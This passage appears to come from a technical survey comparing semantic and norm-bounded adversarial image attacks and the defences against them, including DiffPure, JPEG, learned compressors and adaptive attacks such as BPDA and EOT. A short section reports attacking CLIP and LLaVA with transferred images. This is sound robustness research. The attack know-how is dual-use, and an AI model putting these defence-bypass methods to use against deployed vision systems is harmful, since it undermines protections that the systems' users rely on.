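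cAdv did better under the larger smoothing window than under the 2 × 2 window, so loss of fine detail can't explain its weaker 2 × 2 result. A 2 × 2 window has no centre pixel and may shift the picture slightly, which could be enough to defeat an example that depends on a delicate response. The texture attack did better than cAdv under 2 × 2 smoothing and worse under JPEG, so its fine detail makes it vulnerable to some operations but not all.

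Both semantic attacks also transferred better than the gradient attack. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time with cAdv, 24.5% with tAdv and 17.3% with the gradient attack. The rates on VGG-19 were 31.0%, 34.8% and 13.0%, respectively. However, the gradient attack was a weak baseline because it used neither momentum nor input diversity.

The gradient attack succeeded on 1.4% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and 1.1% against an ordinary ResNet-152. It barely transferred even to the ordinary model, so adversarial training had few successful attacks to prevent. The four-cluster cAdv attack did almost equally well on the two models, at 14.1% and 12.5%, while tAdv fell from 10.9% on the ordinary model to 2.1% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore seems to have helped against the texture changes but barely against the colour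 changes.

More realistic colours made cAdv less effective against defences. Increasing the number of clusters from one to eight lowered its success against JPEG from 52.3% to 38.2%, and also lowered it under every smoothing and colour-depth setting. People found the eight-cluster images harder to tell from real ones, however. The trade-off was much less clear for transfer to the two ResNet-152 models, where cAdv did best with two clusters.

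The SAE attack, which randomly changes hue and saturation, produced the target label on only 1.2% of images, even on the undefended ResNet-50. This result is weak evidence about untargeted attacks, since SAE was among the stronger of the older attacks in the next set of tests, where any wrong label counted as a success.

### Natural Color Fool

Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool, which recolours a photograph with realistic palettes, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They compared it with five earlier colour attacks but no norm-bounded ones. The next table gives untargeted success rates for some of these attacks, all made on ResNet-18. The first row gives the error rate on unaltered photographs.

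| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| ACE | 26.0 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| ColorFool | 27.8 | 22.9 | 28.1 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| SAE | 46.9 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1 | 66.7 | 48.3 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

Natural Color Fool is much more successful than the other attacks on every target, including the transformers ViT-S and DeiT-S. ACE and ColorFool are weak on these targets, and on DeiT-S each adds less than four percentage points to the ordinary error rate. Yet ACE fools its own surrogate 99.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Natural Color Fool.

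For the defence tests, Yuan and colleagues switched to an Inception-v3 surrogate. They placed JPEG compression, NRP, greyscale conversion and ComDefend, a learned compression defence, in front of VGG-19. They tested random resizing and padding with a different, more accurate classifier, so those results are not comparable with the others.

| Attack | VGG-19, undefended | JPEG | NRP | ComDefend | Greyscale | Resizing and padding |
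|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 47.4 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 65.8 | 31.1 | 8.9 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 37.9 | 26.0 |

The surrogate and the target are different models, so these figures measure transfer and survival against defences together, which few of the norm-bounded benchmarks do. JPEG compression and NRP gave no protection.

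Yuan and colleagues say that some defences boost their attack, but most of the apparent boost probably comes from damage that the defences do to every image. JPEG raised the attack's success rate by 4.9 percentage points, but it raised the error rate on clean photographs by 6.0. ComDefend raised the two rates by 15.8 and 16.8 points. Only NRP raised the attack's success rate more than the clean error rate, by 8.5 points against 5.4. It is safer to conclude that these defences leave the recolouring in place, as Yuan and colleagues also found when they inspected the processed images.

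Greyscale conversion did much better than the trained purifier. It cut the success rate from 57.7% to 37.9%, and 26.7 points of what remained were errors the classifier makes on grey images even without an attack. This is to be expected, since the conversion discards colour and keeps brightness. Its drawback is that it more than doubles the errors on clean images.

The attack also worked well against adversarially trained models. One, a ResNeXt network that smooths its internal features, misclassified 19.8% of clean images and 60.1% of recoloured ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that smoothing features helps little when the attack adds no high-frequency noise. Even ColorFool raised this model's error rate to 46.3%, so a colour attack that transfers poorly to ordinary transformers can still be effective against a model trained only on small perturbations.

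### Adversarially trained models under both kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues tested that last point with both semantic and norm-bounded attacks. Their semantic attack changes an image's colour and texture by rescaling the style statistics of a network's features. They strengthened it with momentum and input diversity. The norm-bounded attacks combined input diversity and gradient blurring with either momentum or Admix, which blends other images into the input while computing the gradient.

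All the attacks used the same three ordinary surrogates. The attacker raised the budget in five steps and stopped once a second group of ordinary models had lost confidence in the true label, up to a limit of 20 pixel levels for the norm-bounded attacks. This kept each change close to the smallest that was likely to transfer. The table shows the target's accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The norm-bounded column shows results for the Admix version, which transferred better to ordinary models.

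| Target model | Clean images | Norm-bounded | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 66.9 | 64.1 | 28.5 |
| Free adversarial training | 77.3 | 73.0 | 35.1 |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 67.6 | 65.7 | 37.4 |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 72.2 | 69.9 | 40.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 80.3 | 78.1 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 99.9 | 78.1 | 43.5 |
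| RVT-Tiny | 96.7 | 26.3 | 33.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 96.1 | 41.4 | 63.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 99.5 | 78.6 | 86.0 |
| Swin-L | 99.1 | 58.7 | 61.8 |

On the first five models, which were trained on L-infinity perturbations, the norm-bounded attack lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.3 percentage points and the semantic attack by 30.2 to 42.2 points. The semantic attack lowered their accuracy more than a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 did, even though it had no access to the models. Adversarial training with a small pixel budget evidently gives little protection against a strong change of style.

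The norm-bounded attack was instead stronger on all of the last four models, which had no adversarial training. Liu and colleagues also report that this attack fooled an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 82.5% of the time, and the semantic attack 58.3%. So neither family transfers better in general. DeepAugment, whose training includes heavily altered pictures with unchanged content, held up relatively well against the semantic attack.

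Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap on the adversarially trained models. First, none of the surrogates was adversarially trained, and the RFA results showed that using such a surrogate can make norm-bounded attacks much stronger against these models. Second, the stopping rule kept the norm-bounded changes small. Liu and colleagues score each success by the inverse of its budget, and their average score for the Admix attack implies a typical budget of about 7.7 pixel levels (a harmonic mean over the successful examples), well below the allowed 20. That may be enough to fool ordinary models but far too little for robust ones.

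The weaker semantic attacks in the same tests had little effect. ReColorAdv, which allows only small colour shifts, lowered the accuracy of the fast adversarially trained model from 66.9% to 62.8%. The original feature attack, without momentum or input diversity, lowered it to 59.3%. On the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, the original attack succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strengthened version. The two versions also differed in their limits and number of steps, but techniques borrowed from norm-bounded attacks probably account for much of the gain.

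### Diffusion attacks against norm-bounded ones

The tests that introduced DiffAttack, which searches a diffusion model's latent space, are the only other ones with both families in the same tables. They include Natural Color Fool and several norm-bounded attacks at their usual settings, among them S²I-FGSM, which varies the image's frequencies while computing the gradient. The next table gives the average accuracy of about ten unseen models for each surrogate. Without an attack, the average is 89.4%, and lower figures again mean stronger attacks.

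| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | S²I-FGSM | Natural Color Fool | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 39.2 |
| VGG-19 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.0 | 59.7 | 38.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 40.1 | 31.4 | 20.5 | 53.5 | 22.2 |
| Swin-B | 53.7 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 56.3 | 38.8 |

MI-FGSM, the plain momentum attack from 2017, transferred better than Natural Color Fool from every surrogate. The wide lead reported in the Natural Color Fool paper was over other colour attacks. DiffAttack transferred best from four of the six surrogates, though its lead was less than two percentage points when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or Swin-B. Norm-bounded attacks transferred best from the other two.

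The averages don't show that the stronger attack depended on the target. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the norm-bounded S²I-FGSM was stronger on VGG-19, a network similar to the surrogate, cutting its accuracy to 9.2%, compared with 24.4% for the diffusion-based DiffAttack. DiffAttack transferred better to ViT-B, a transformer with a different design, cutting its accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 63.9% for S²I-FGSM. The independent 2026 benchmark found a similar pattern for DiffAttack and MI-FGSM, though GRA beat them both.

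Which attack is most robust to defences depends on whether one measures the accuracy a purifier restores or the model's final accuracy. The DiffAttack paper reports the accuracy restored by each purifier when placed in front of Inception-v3, the surrogate. By that measure DiffAttack was the most robust, since DiffPure restored only 13.9 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for PI-FGSM and 38.4 for MI-FGSM. But before purification, PI-FGSM had reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while DiffAttack had left it at 13.9%. Adding the restored accuracy to the accuracy before purification gives the following totals.

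| Attack | Accuracy before purification | After NRP | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.0 | 5.9 | 38.4 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.0 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
| S²I-FGSM | 0.0 | 3.2 | 47.0 |
| Natural Color Fool | 17.4 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| DiffAttack | 13.9 | 16.2 | 27.8 |

After DiffPure, PI-FGSM still did more damage than DiffAttack, and after NRP, all three of these norm-bounded attacks did. Final accuracy is what matters to a defender, and by that measure these tests don't support the claim that semantic attacks always survive purification better. The results are consistent with the arithmetic of adding noise, since DiffPure undid much less of the two semantic attacks than of S²I-FGSM. PI-FGSM spreads its excess change over neighbouring pixels, which may help it survive purification too.

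On defended models other than the surrogate, DiffAttack was stronger than every norm-bounded attack against HGD and against random resizing and padding. PI-FGSM was stronger than DiffAttack against randomised smoothing, reducing accuracy to 37.1% compared with 52.8% for DiffAttack. Natural Color Fool reduced it further, to 29.0%.

### Diffusion attacks against older semantic ones

Chen and colleagues compared their Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) with eight earlier semantic attacks, but not with any norm-bounded attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's average success rate on nine unseen models was 59.5%, compared with 41.9% for Natural Color Fool and 17.2% for ColorFool. The average error rate on unmodified images was about 7%.

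ACA's advantage over the older Natural Color Fool came almost entirely from targets that differ from the surrogate. On MobileNet-v2, Natural Color Fool scored slightly higher, at 71.2% against ACA's 69.3%. On the transformer Swin-B, ACA scored 51.9% and Natural Color Fool 19.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because ACA's search stays among natural-looking images whatever the surrogate is, and because its diffusion model contains attention layers like those of a transformer. If the second reason is right, the diffusion model acts partly as an extra surrogate, which a norm-bounded attacker usually doesn't have.

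Their defence tests are unusually clear because they include results for the same target without preprocessing. The surrogate was a ViT-B and the target was an Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | No preprocessing | JPEG | Reduced colour depth | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| ColorFool | 17.8 | 18.0 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| SAE | 25.7 | 25.7 | 43.5 | 39.8 |
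| Natural Color Fool | 27.4 | 26.8 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| ACA | 59.8 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 63.7 |

JPEG compression changed each of these success rates by at most 0.7 percentage points. DiffPure and colour reduction made every attack more successful, partly because they also made the classifier less accurate on clean photographs. These results are the best evidence that semantic changes can both transfer to unseen models and survive defences, though the experiment did not include a norm-bounded attack for comparison. Passing photographs through ACA's diffusion model without attacking them raised ordinary models' average error rate only from 6.8% to 7.4%, so reconstruction alone does not explain ACA's success.

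*TRAIL*, which adapts the diffusion model's weights to each photograph, did better still in the tests by Xue and colleagues. With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, it succeeded on an average of 75.3% of images across seven unseen models, compared with 62.3% for DiffAttack, 58.1% for ACA and 46.9% for Natural Color Fool. However, ACA did better than TRAIL on the transformer ViT-B/32, by 56.8% to 52.2%.

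Xue and colleagues report success rates for TRAIL of 56.8% against JPEG and 77.4% against DiffPure, the highest of the eight attacks in both cases. The DiffPure figure is hard to interpret because every attack scored at least 55.3% against DiffPure, including SAE, which scored only 14.0% against JPEG. Such high rates for weak attacks suggest that the purifier itself was badly damaging the images, but the defence results don't include the error rate on clean images, which would show whether it was. The comparison also includes no norm-bounded attacks, so it can't support their claim that TRAIL beats existing restricted attacks against defences.

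Results for the same attack vary widely from paper to paper. Natural Color Fool succeeded against JPEG 62.6% of the time in its own paper, 26.8% in the ACA tests and 28.7% in the TRAIL tests. Against DiffPure, it succeeded 39.6% of the time in the ACA tests and 68.7% in the TRAIL tests. The papers used different surrogates, and at least some of the classifiers behind the defences also differed. A success rate against JPEG therefore depends on the test setup as well as the attack, and subtracting one paper's figure from another's would be meaningless.

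### Vision-language models

Xue and colleagues also tested their examples on two models that connect images with text. They gave CLIP 1,000 text labels and took the best match as its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about images, could not take that many labels in one prompt, so the researchers asked it whether each image belonged to its correct category. The table gives error rates for examples made on ResNet-50.

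| Attack | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 6.9 |
| ColorFool | 33.9 | 6.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 38.1 | 7.6 |
| DiffAttack | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| ACA | 56.3 | 22.0 |
| TRAIL | 70.4 | 25.1 |

The colour attacks had almost no effect on LLaVA, while the diffusion attacks had some. A small convolutional network can therefore serve as the surrogate for an attack on a much larger and more varied model, although most attempts fail. The two columns measure different things, since one counts how often a suggested label is rejected and the other how often a wrong label is chosen from 1,000. A rejection could be correct if the attack changed what the picture shows.

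These tests compare semantic attacks with one another and include no norm-bounded attacks, so they are not evidence that vision-language models are more vulnerable to semantic changes than to pixel noise. LLaVA-1.5 is also far less capable than the systems in use in 2026, so its error rates may not apply to them.

### How much of the success comes from larger changes

In these papers, strong semantic attacks often get through defences designed for small noise, while weak ones transfer poorly even to undefended models. An attack's strength seems to depend partly on how much it changes the picture. Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tested versions of Natural Color Fool with parts removed, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target each time.

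| Version | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 11.4 |
| Gradient search only, starting from the photograph's own colours | 18.6 |
| Best of 50 realistic palettes, with no gradient search or restarts | 42.2 |
| Full attack | about 57.7 |

The gradient search alone barely raised the error rate. Swapping in a new palette caused most of the increase, even though the attacker used the surrogate only to choose among 50 candidates. Many of the successes may therefore come from a general weakness to unusual colours rather than a precisely optimised change.

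By contrast, the colour attack PerC-AL produced images in the DiffAttack tests that were almost as close to real photographs as unaltered images were. This was measured by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. But with a ResNet-50 surrogate, PerC-AL lowered the average accuracy of unseen models only from 89.4% to 86.8%. It seems to have transferred so little because it kept its changes very small.

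An attacker who sets the strength of a diffusion attack faces the same trade-off. Xue and colleagues measured it for TRAIL by varying the amount of added noise, but they recorded success only on the surrogate, MobileNet-v2. Jiang and colleagues describe fooling the model and preserving the image as inherently conflicting goals. When one score rewards both, the search can raise it by letting the image drift from the original. Their attack, APA, therefore pursues the two goals in separate stages.

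The drift can be large enough to invalidate an apparently successful attack. Chen and colleagues concede that ACA sometimes changes the main subject of the picture, perhaps because the automatic caption described it badly. Their image-quality scores can't detect this. NIMA, an automatic score, is computed without comparing the image to the original, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject would still score well. ACA's images scored higher on NIMA than the unaltered photographs, at 5.54 against 5.15.

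The trade-off holds when an attacker adjusts one method, but a better method can improve both transfer and appearance. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffAttack transferred better than Natural Color Fool and also had the lower FID, 62.6 against 70.9. Unaltered images scored 57.8. The norm-bounded attacks in that comparison scored from 79.8 for S²I-FGSM to 97.9 for PI-FGSM, except for TI-FGSM, which scored 66.0 but transferred much less well than DiffAttack. At those settings, the norm-bounded attacks generally changed images more conspicuously, including PI-FGSM, which did well against DiffPure. However, FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't show that two attacks changed a given photograph equally.

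None of these papers compared how well the two families transfer when their changes are equally visible. The closest test was a 2021 contest in which teams could alter 5,000 ImageNet photographs in any way, without access to the target models. Human referees gave no credit for pictures whose content had changed and rated the quality of the rest on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues placed first among 1,559 teams with a norm-bounded attack that used the smallest perturbation budget that fooled a set of validation models.

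## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

In nearly all the defence tests so far, the attacker made the images without planning for a defence, and the testers then compressed or purified them. Such a test shows only that the defence disrupts those particular images, and others might still get through. Write *g* for the defence and *f* for the classifier behind it. The attacker optimised the images against *f*, but the system in use computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), a different function with adversarial examples of its own. An adaptive attacker searches for those directly:

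$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f(g(x')), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

Arnab and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a segmentation network, with an L-infinity budget of 8 pixel levels. They scored the network from 0 to 100 by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Judging by the ratios they report, it scored about 72 on clean images, and an iterative attack cut that to 15.5. Random JPEG compression brought the score back up to 47.7, but it fell to 19.7 when they recomputed the attack with the compression step included.

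The attacker has the model's weights in all the tests below, so the tests measure the effect of knowing the defence, not transfer to an unseen model.

### Computing gradients through a defence

The adaptive attacker needs a gradient through *g*, and many defences don't have a usable one. JPEG rounds its coefficients, and the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient through a smoother stand-in. The simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. A closer one for JPEG replaces the rounding with a smooth curve. Shin and Song built such a differentiable JPEG in 2017, and Räber and colleagues credit them with showing that attackers could bypass the compression defence entirely. An attacker can also train a network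 to imitate the defence and take gradients from that network.

Random defences cause a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random resizing may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over *K* random draws *t*ₖ of the defence:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_k(x)), y\big).$$

Arnab and colleagues used 10 draws. The input-diversity attack does something similar with one random resizing per step, so it is partly adapted to a resizing defence even if the attacker did not intend this.

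*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, was the turning point for preprocessing defences. It introduced BPDA and used it, along with averaging, to attack many recent defences that had seemed strong mainly because their gradients were useless to an attacker. Arnab and colleagues list random resizing and the HGD denoiser among the defences that researchers had defeated by then. Later transfer benchmarks still include both, but their results apply only to attackers who don't take the defence into account.

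Räber and colleagues report an extreme case of gradient masking, which hides a weakness without removing it. They placed Hyperprior, a learned image compressor, in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. PGD with exact gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as without an attack. PGD that ignored the compressor reduced accuracy to 48.76%, and gradients from an imitation network reduced it to 0.98%. In a separate run, replacing the exact gradients with random numbers worked about as well.

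Repeating a defence can have the same effect. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the model kept 67.92% accuracy against an attack computed through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% against one computed through a single round.

### Adapting to one transformation can weaken an attack on another

Arnab and colleagues also tested attacks made for one transformation against the others. Each row of the table is an attack, each column is the transformation applied to the network's input, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. The budget is again 8 levels.

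| Attack made for | No defence | JPEG | Blur | Colour jitter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.5 | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| JPEG | 11.6 | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 |
| Colour jitter | 12.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Greyscale | 24.4 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |

Adapting the attack to JPEG made it much weaker against greyscale conversion. The network scored 50.0, compared with 25.2 under the attack that was not adapted to any defence. Adapting to blur weakened the attack against greyscale conversion by almost the same amount. The attack adapted to colour jitter was stronger than the JPEG-adapted attack even against JPEG.

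Arnab and colleagues leave the reason open. An attacker who plans for JPEG or blur may rely on smooth colour shifts, which survive both operations but disappear in greyscale. Planning for greyscale would lead the attacker to change brightness instead, which JPEG preserves better than colour.

They say a defender might gain security by keeping the transformation secret. Their results suggest this protection would be weak. The greyscale attack held the score to 24.4 or less in every column, so an attacker who prepared for greyscale would still do well if the defender used one of the other transformations. However, the tests covered only one network and four transformations, and they ask whether any attack could work against all transformations without modelling each one.

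### The dispute over DiffPure

A diffusion purifier is much harder to differentiate than JPEG. One purification can take a hundred or more passes through a network, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second differential equation and so needs little memory. They averaged over 20 random runs and attacked with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks.

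DiffPure's robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, more than five percentage points above that of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra training data.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the gradients used to attack DiffPure. These came from the adjoint method, which is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Averaging over random runs can't explain the drop, because the original test did that too.

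The next table compares the original figures with theirs. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 and the ImageNet one a ResNet-50.

| Dataset and budget | Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 70.64 | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 78.58 | 81.70 | 79.45 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 40.93 | not reported | 38.71 |

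The L-infinity result on CIFAR-10 reversed the ranking. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 66.01% accuracy, nearly 20 points more than DiffPure. The other two results barely changed, which people who cite the re-evaluation as a general defeat of DiffPure tend to leave out. However, the ImageNet attack used only 20 PGD steps instead of 200, so a longer attack might have lowered the ImageNet figure too.

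Weak attacks can also hide differences between defences. The purifier GDMP can steer its output towards the attacked image, which preserves content and improves accuracy on clean images. Lee and Kim tested three versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
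| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Under BPDA, the three versions look equally robust. With better gradients, the version that best preserves clean images keeps almost no accuracy under attack, presumably because the guidance restores the adversarial change along with the content.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) approached the same problem differently in *DiffAttack*, which is unrelated to the semantic attack of that name. Gradients that pass through many denoising steps tend to vanish or explode, so they added a loss at intermediate steps that pushes the purifier's reconstruction off course. With L-infinity budgets, they report robust accuracy lower by over 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by over 10% on ImageNet at 4/255, than under the best earlier attacks. This is further reason to suspect that a stronger attack could lower the ImageNet figure in the table.

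Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier that purifies each image eight times, adding more noise in later rounds. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 42.15% on ImageNet at 4/255. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, rather than one designed for it.

Räber and colleagues attacked a weakened version of the purifier with nine diffusion steps, few enough to differentiate through in full. They used 64 ImageNet images that the system had classified correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 PGD steps. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, or about 20% after allowing for images the system misclassifies without an attack. This doesn't contradict the 42.15%, because the test used twice the budget, a weaker version of the defence and only 64 images, but it gives no reason to trust the purifier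 at larger budgets.

Their test also shows why it is hard to count successful attacks on a defence that uses randomness. The model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. It classified only 14.1% of the images correctly at every step of the attack, half its average accuracy. The average matters more for a system that classifies each upload once, but accuracy against an attacker who can keep trying is closer to the lower figure.

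*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the original robustness gains were overestimated and cites a second re-evaluation that found a similar figure, 45.83%. It also notes that researchers still disagree on how to treat randomness in such tests. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, follows Lee and Kim's procedure, with PGD, 20 random draws and 512 test images.

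Lee and Kim's procedure has become common practice, but its results are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack could lower them. With 512 images, the choice of images alone can also move a robust accuracy near 50% by about four percentage points either way. A small lead of one purifier over another is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust.

### Compressors that produce realistic images

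Räber and colleagues tested whether compression defences survive adaptive attacks. They used untargeted L-infinity attacks on ImageNet against JPEG and several learned compressors. The learned compressors included HiFiC, a version of Hyperprior trained for realistic output, and MRIC and CRDR, which have a setting that controls realism.

They used exact gradients, BPDA and an imitation network, as well as two attacks of their own. One maximised the compressor's distortion, and the other took gradients from MRIC or CRDR at a different realism setting from the defender's. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy after ten PGD steps or a comparable attack.

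| Compressor | No attack | Attack ignoring the defence, 4/255 | Strongest adaptive attack, 4/255 | Strongest adaptive attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 5.19 | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 6.65 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 4.98 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80 | 51.04 | 26.68 | 12.20 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06 | 59.28 | 39.00 | 21.10 |
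| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 8.60 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 34.50 | 21.18 |

JPEG preserves more accuracy than CRDR at either setting when the attacker ignores the defence. But it fails almost completely at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the transfer benchmarks, when the attacker takes the defence into account. Under the same kind of attack, accuracy with ELIC, which is not trained for realism, falls to about 5% at 8/255.

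The best evidence that realism helps comes from MRIC and CRDR, where the same compressor runs at two realism settings. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gain. In a longer attack of 400 steps at 4/255, CRDR kept 7.68% accuracy at low realism and 19.22% at high realism, or about 17% and 31% of its clean accuracy. Realism can't be the only factor, though, because ELIC did better than the more realistic HiFiC at 4/255.

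Räber and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the texture that the decoder invents, because the adversarial change must still work after the decoder adds that texture. When they attacked CRDR with exact gradients, the pixel changes followed the edges of objects, and at high realism they also altered the decoder's texture. The reconstructed picture still looked realistic. A norm-bounded attack on such a system therefore works partly by changing texture, as tAdv does without a pixel limit.

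Räber and colleagues claim in their abstract that masked gradients do not explain this robustness, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that more realism doesn't appear to add masking. They measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image, since a jagged loss is a sign of masking. The standard deviation was 0.0544 for the classifier alone, 0.3343 for CRDR at low realism and 0.3156 for CRDR at high realism. The loss therefore varied much more with CRDR than with the classifier alone, but more realism did not make it worse.

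Other results point to some masking in CRDR too:

- At 16/255, gradients from an imitation network left CRDR at high realism with 7.98% accuracy, compared with 13.93% for exact gradients.
- Gradients from a less realistic setting often worked better than those from the setting in use.
- When the defender compressed each image repeatedly, an attack computed through fewer rounds worked better than one that matched the defender's.

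In an appendix, Räber and colleagues concede on the basis of the last result that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

Accuracy also falls as the number of attack steps rises. At 4/255, CRDR at high realism had an accuracy of 36.10% on a 5,000-image sample after ten steps, 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as comparable to the diffusion purifiers based on the ten-step attack, where it scored 35.88% against DiffPure's 38.71%. Neither figure is a good guide to accuracy under a longer attack, because CRDR's accuracy fell so far after ten steps and Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure for only 20 steps on ImageNet.

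Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier doesn't make it more robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure improves such classifiers, but Lee and Kim found the reverse when they attacked with stronger gradients. Adding a diffusion purifier to one CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 69.03% to 58.24%. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading robust ImageNet models, and accuracy dropped on every one, with and without an attack.

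### Do semantic attacks need to adapt?

Some unrestricted attacks apparently succeed without knowledge of the defence. In the ACA tests, neither JPEG nor DiffPure noticeably weakened the diffusion attack, so an attacker would have had little to gain from planning for either. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), which proposes a rival purifier, says that existing defences fail against recent unrestricted attacks. That claim would be true even if the defences had failed only against images made without knowledge of them.

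Other semantic attacks could also become stronger if the attacker planned for the defence. JPEG stopped more than half of the four-cluster cAdv examples that had fooled the undefended network. Since the colour changes are broad, many of these examples had probably only just crossed the decision boundary. An attacker who ran the recolouring search through a differentiable JPEG could push them further past it. Greyscale conversion, which greatly weakened Natural Color Fool, would be even easier to plan for because it is a weighted sum of three colour values and its gradient is exact. The attacker could favour palettes that also change brightness.

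Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against one adaptive attack, StAdv, that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values within a budget. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier and StAdv's displacement bound set to 0.05, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy. It kept 70.0% under an L-infinity attack at 8/255 and 70.9% under an L2 attack with a budget of 1. A classifier adversarially trained on L-infinity perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but 4.8% under StAdv.

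DiffPure's lower score against StAdv doesn't show that bending images is the more effective attack, because a displacement bound can't be converted into an equivalent pixel budget. All three DiffPure figures also come from the original evaluation, before Lee and Kim showed how much adjoint gradients could overstate robustness. A stronger StAdv attack might lower the score well below 55.0%. Results for bending may not hold for recolouring.

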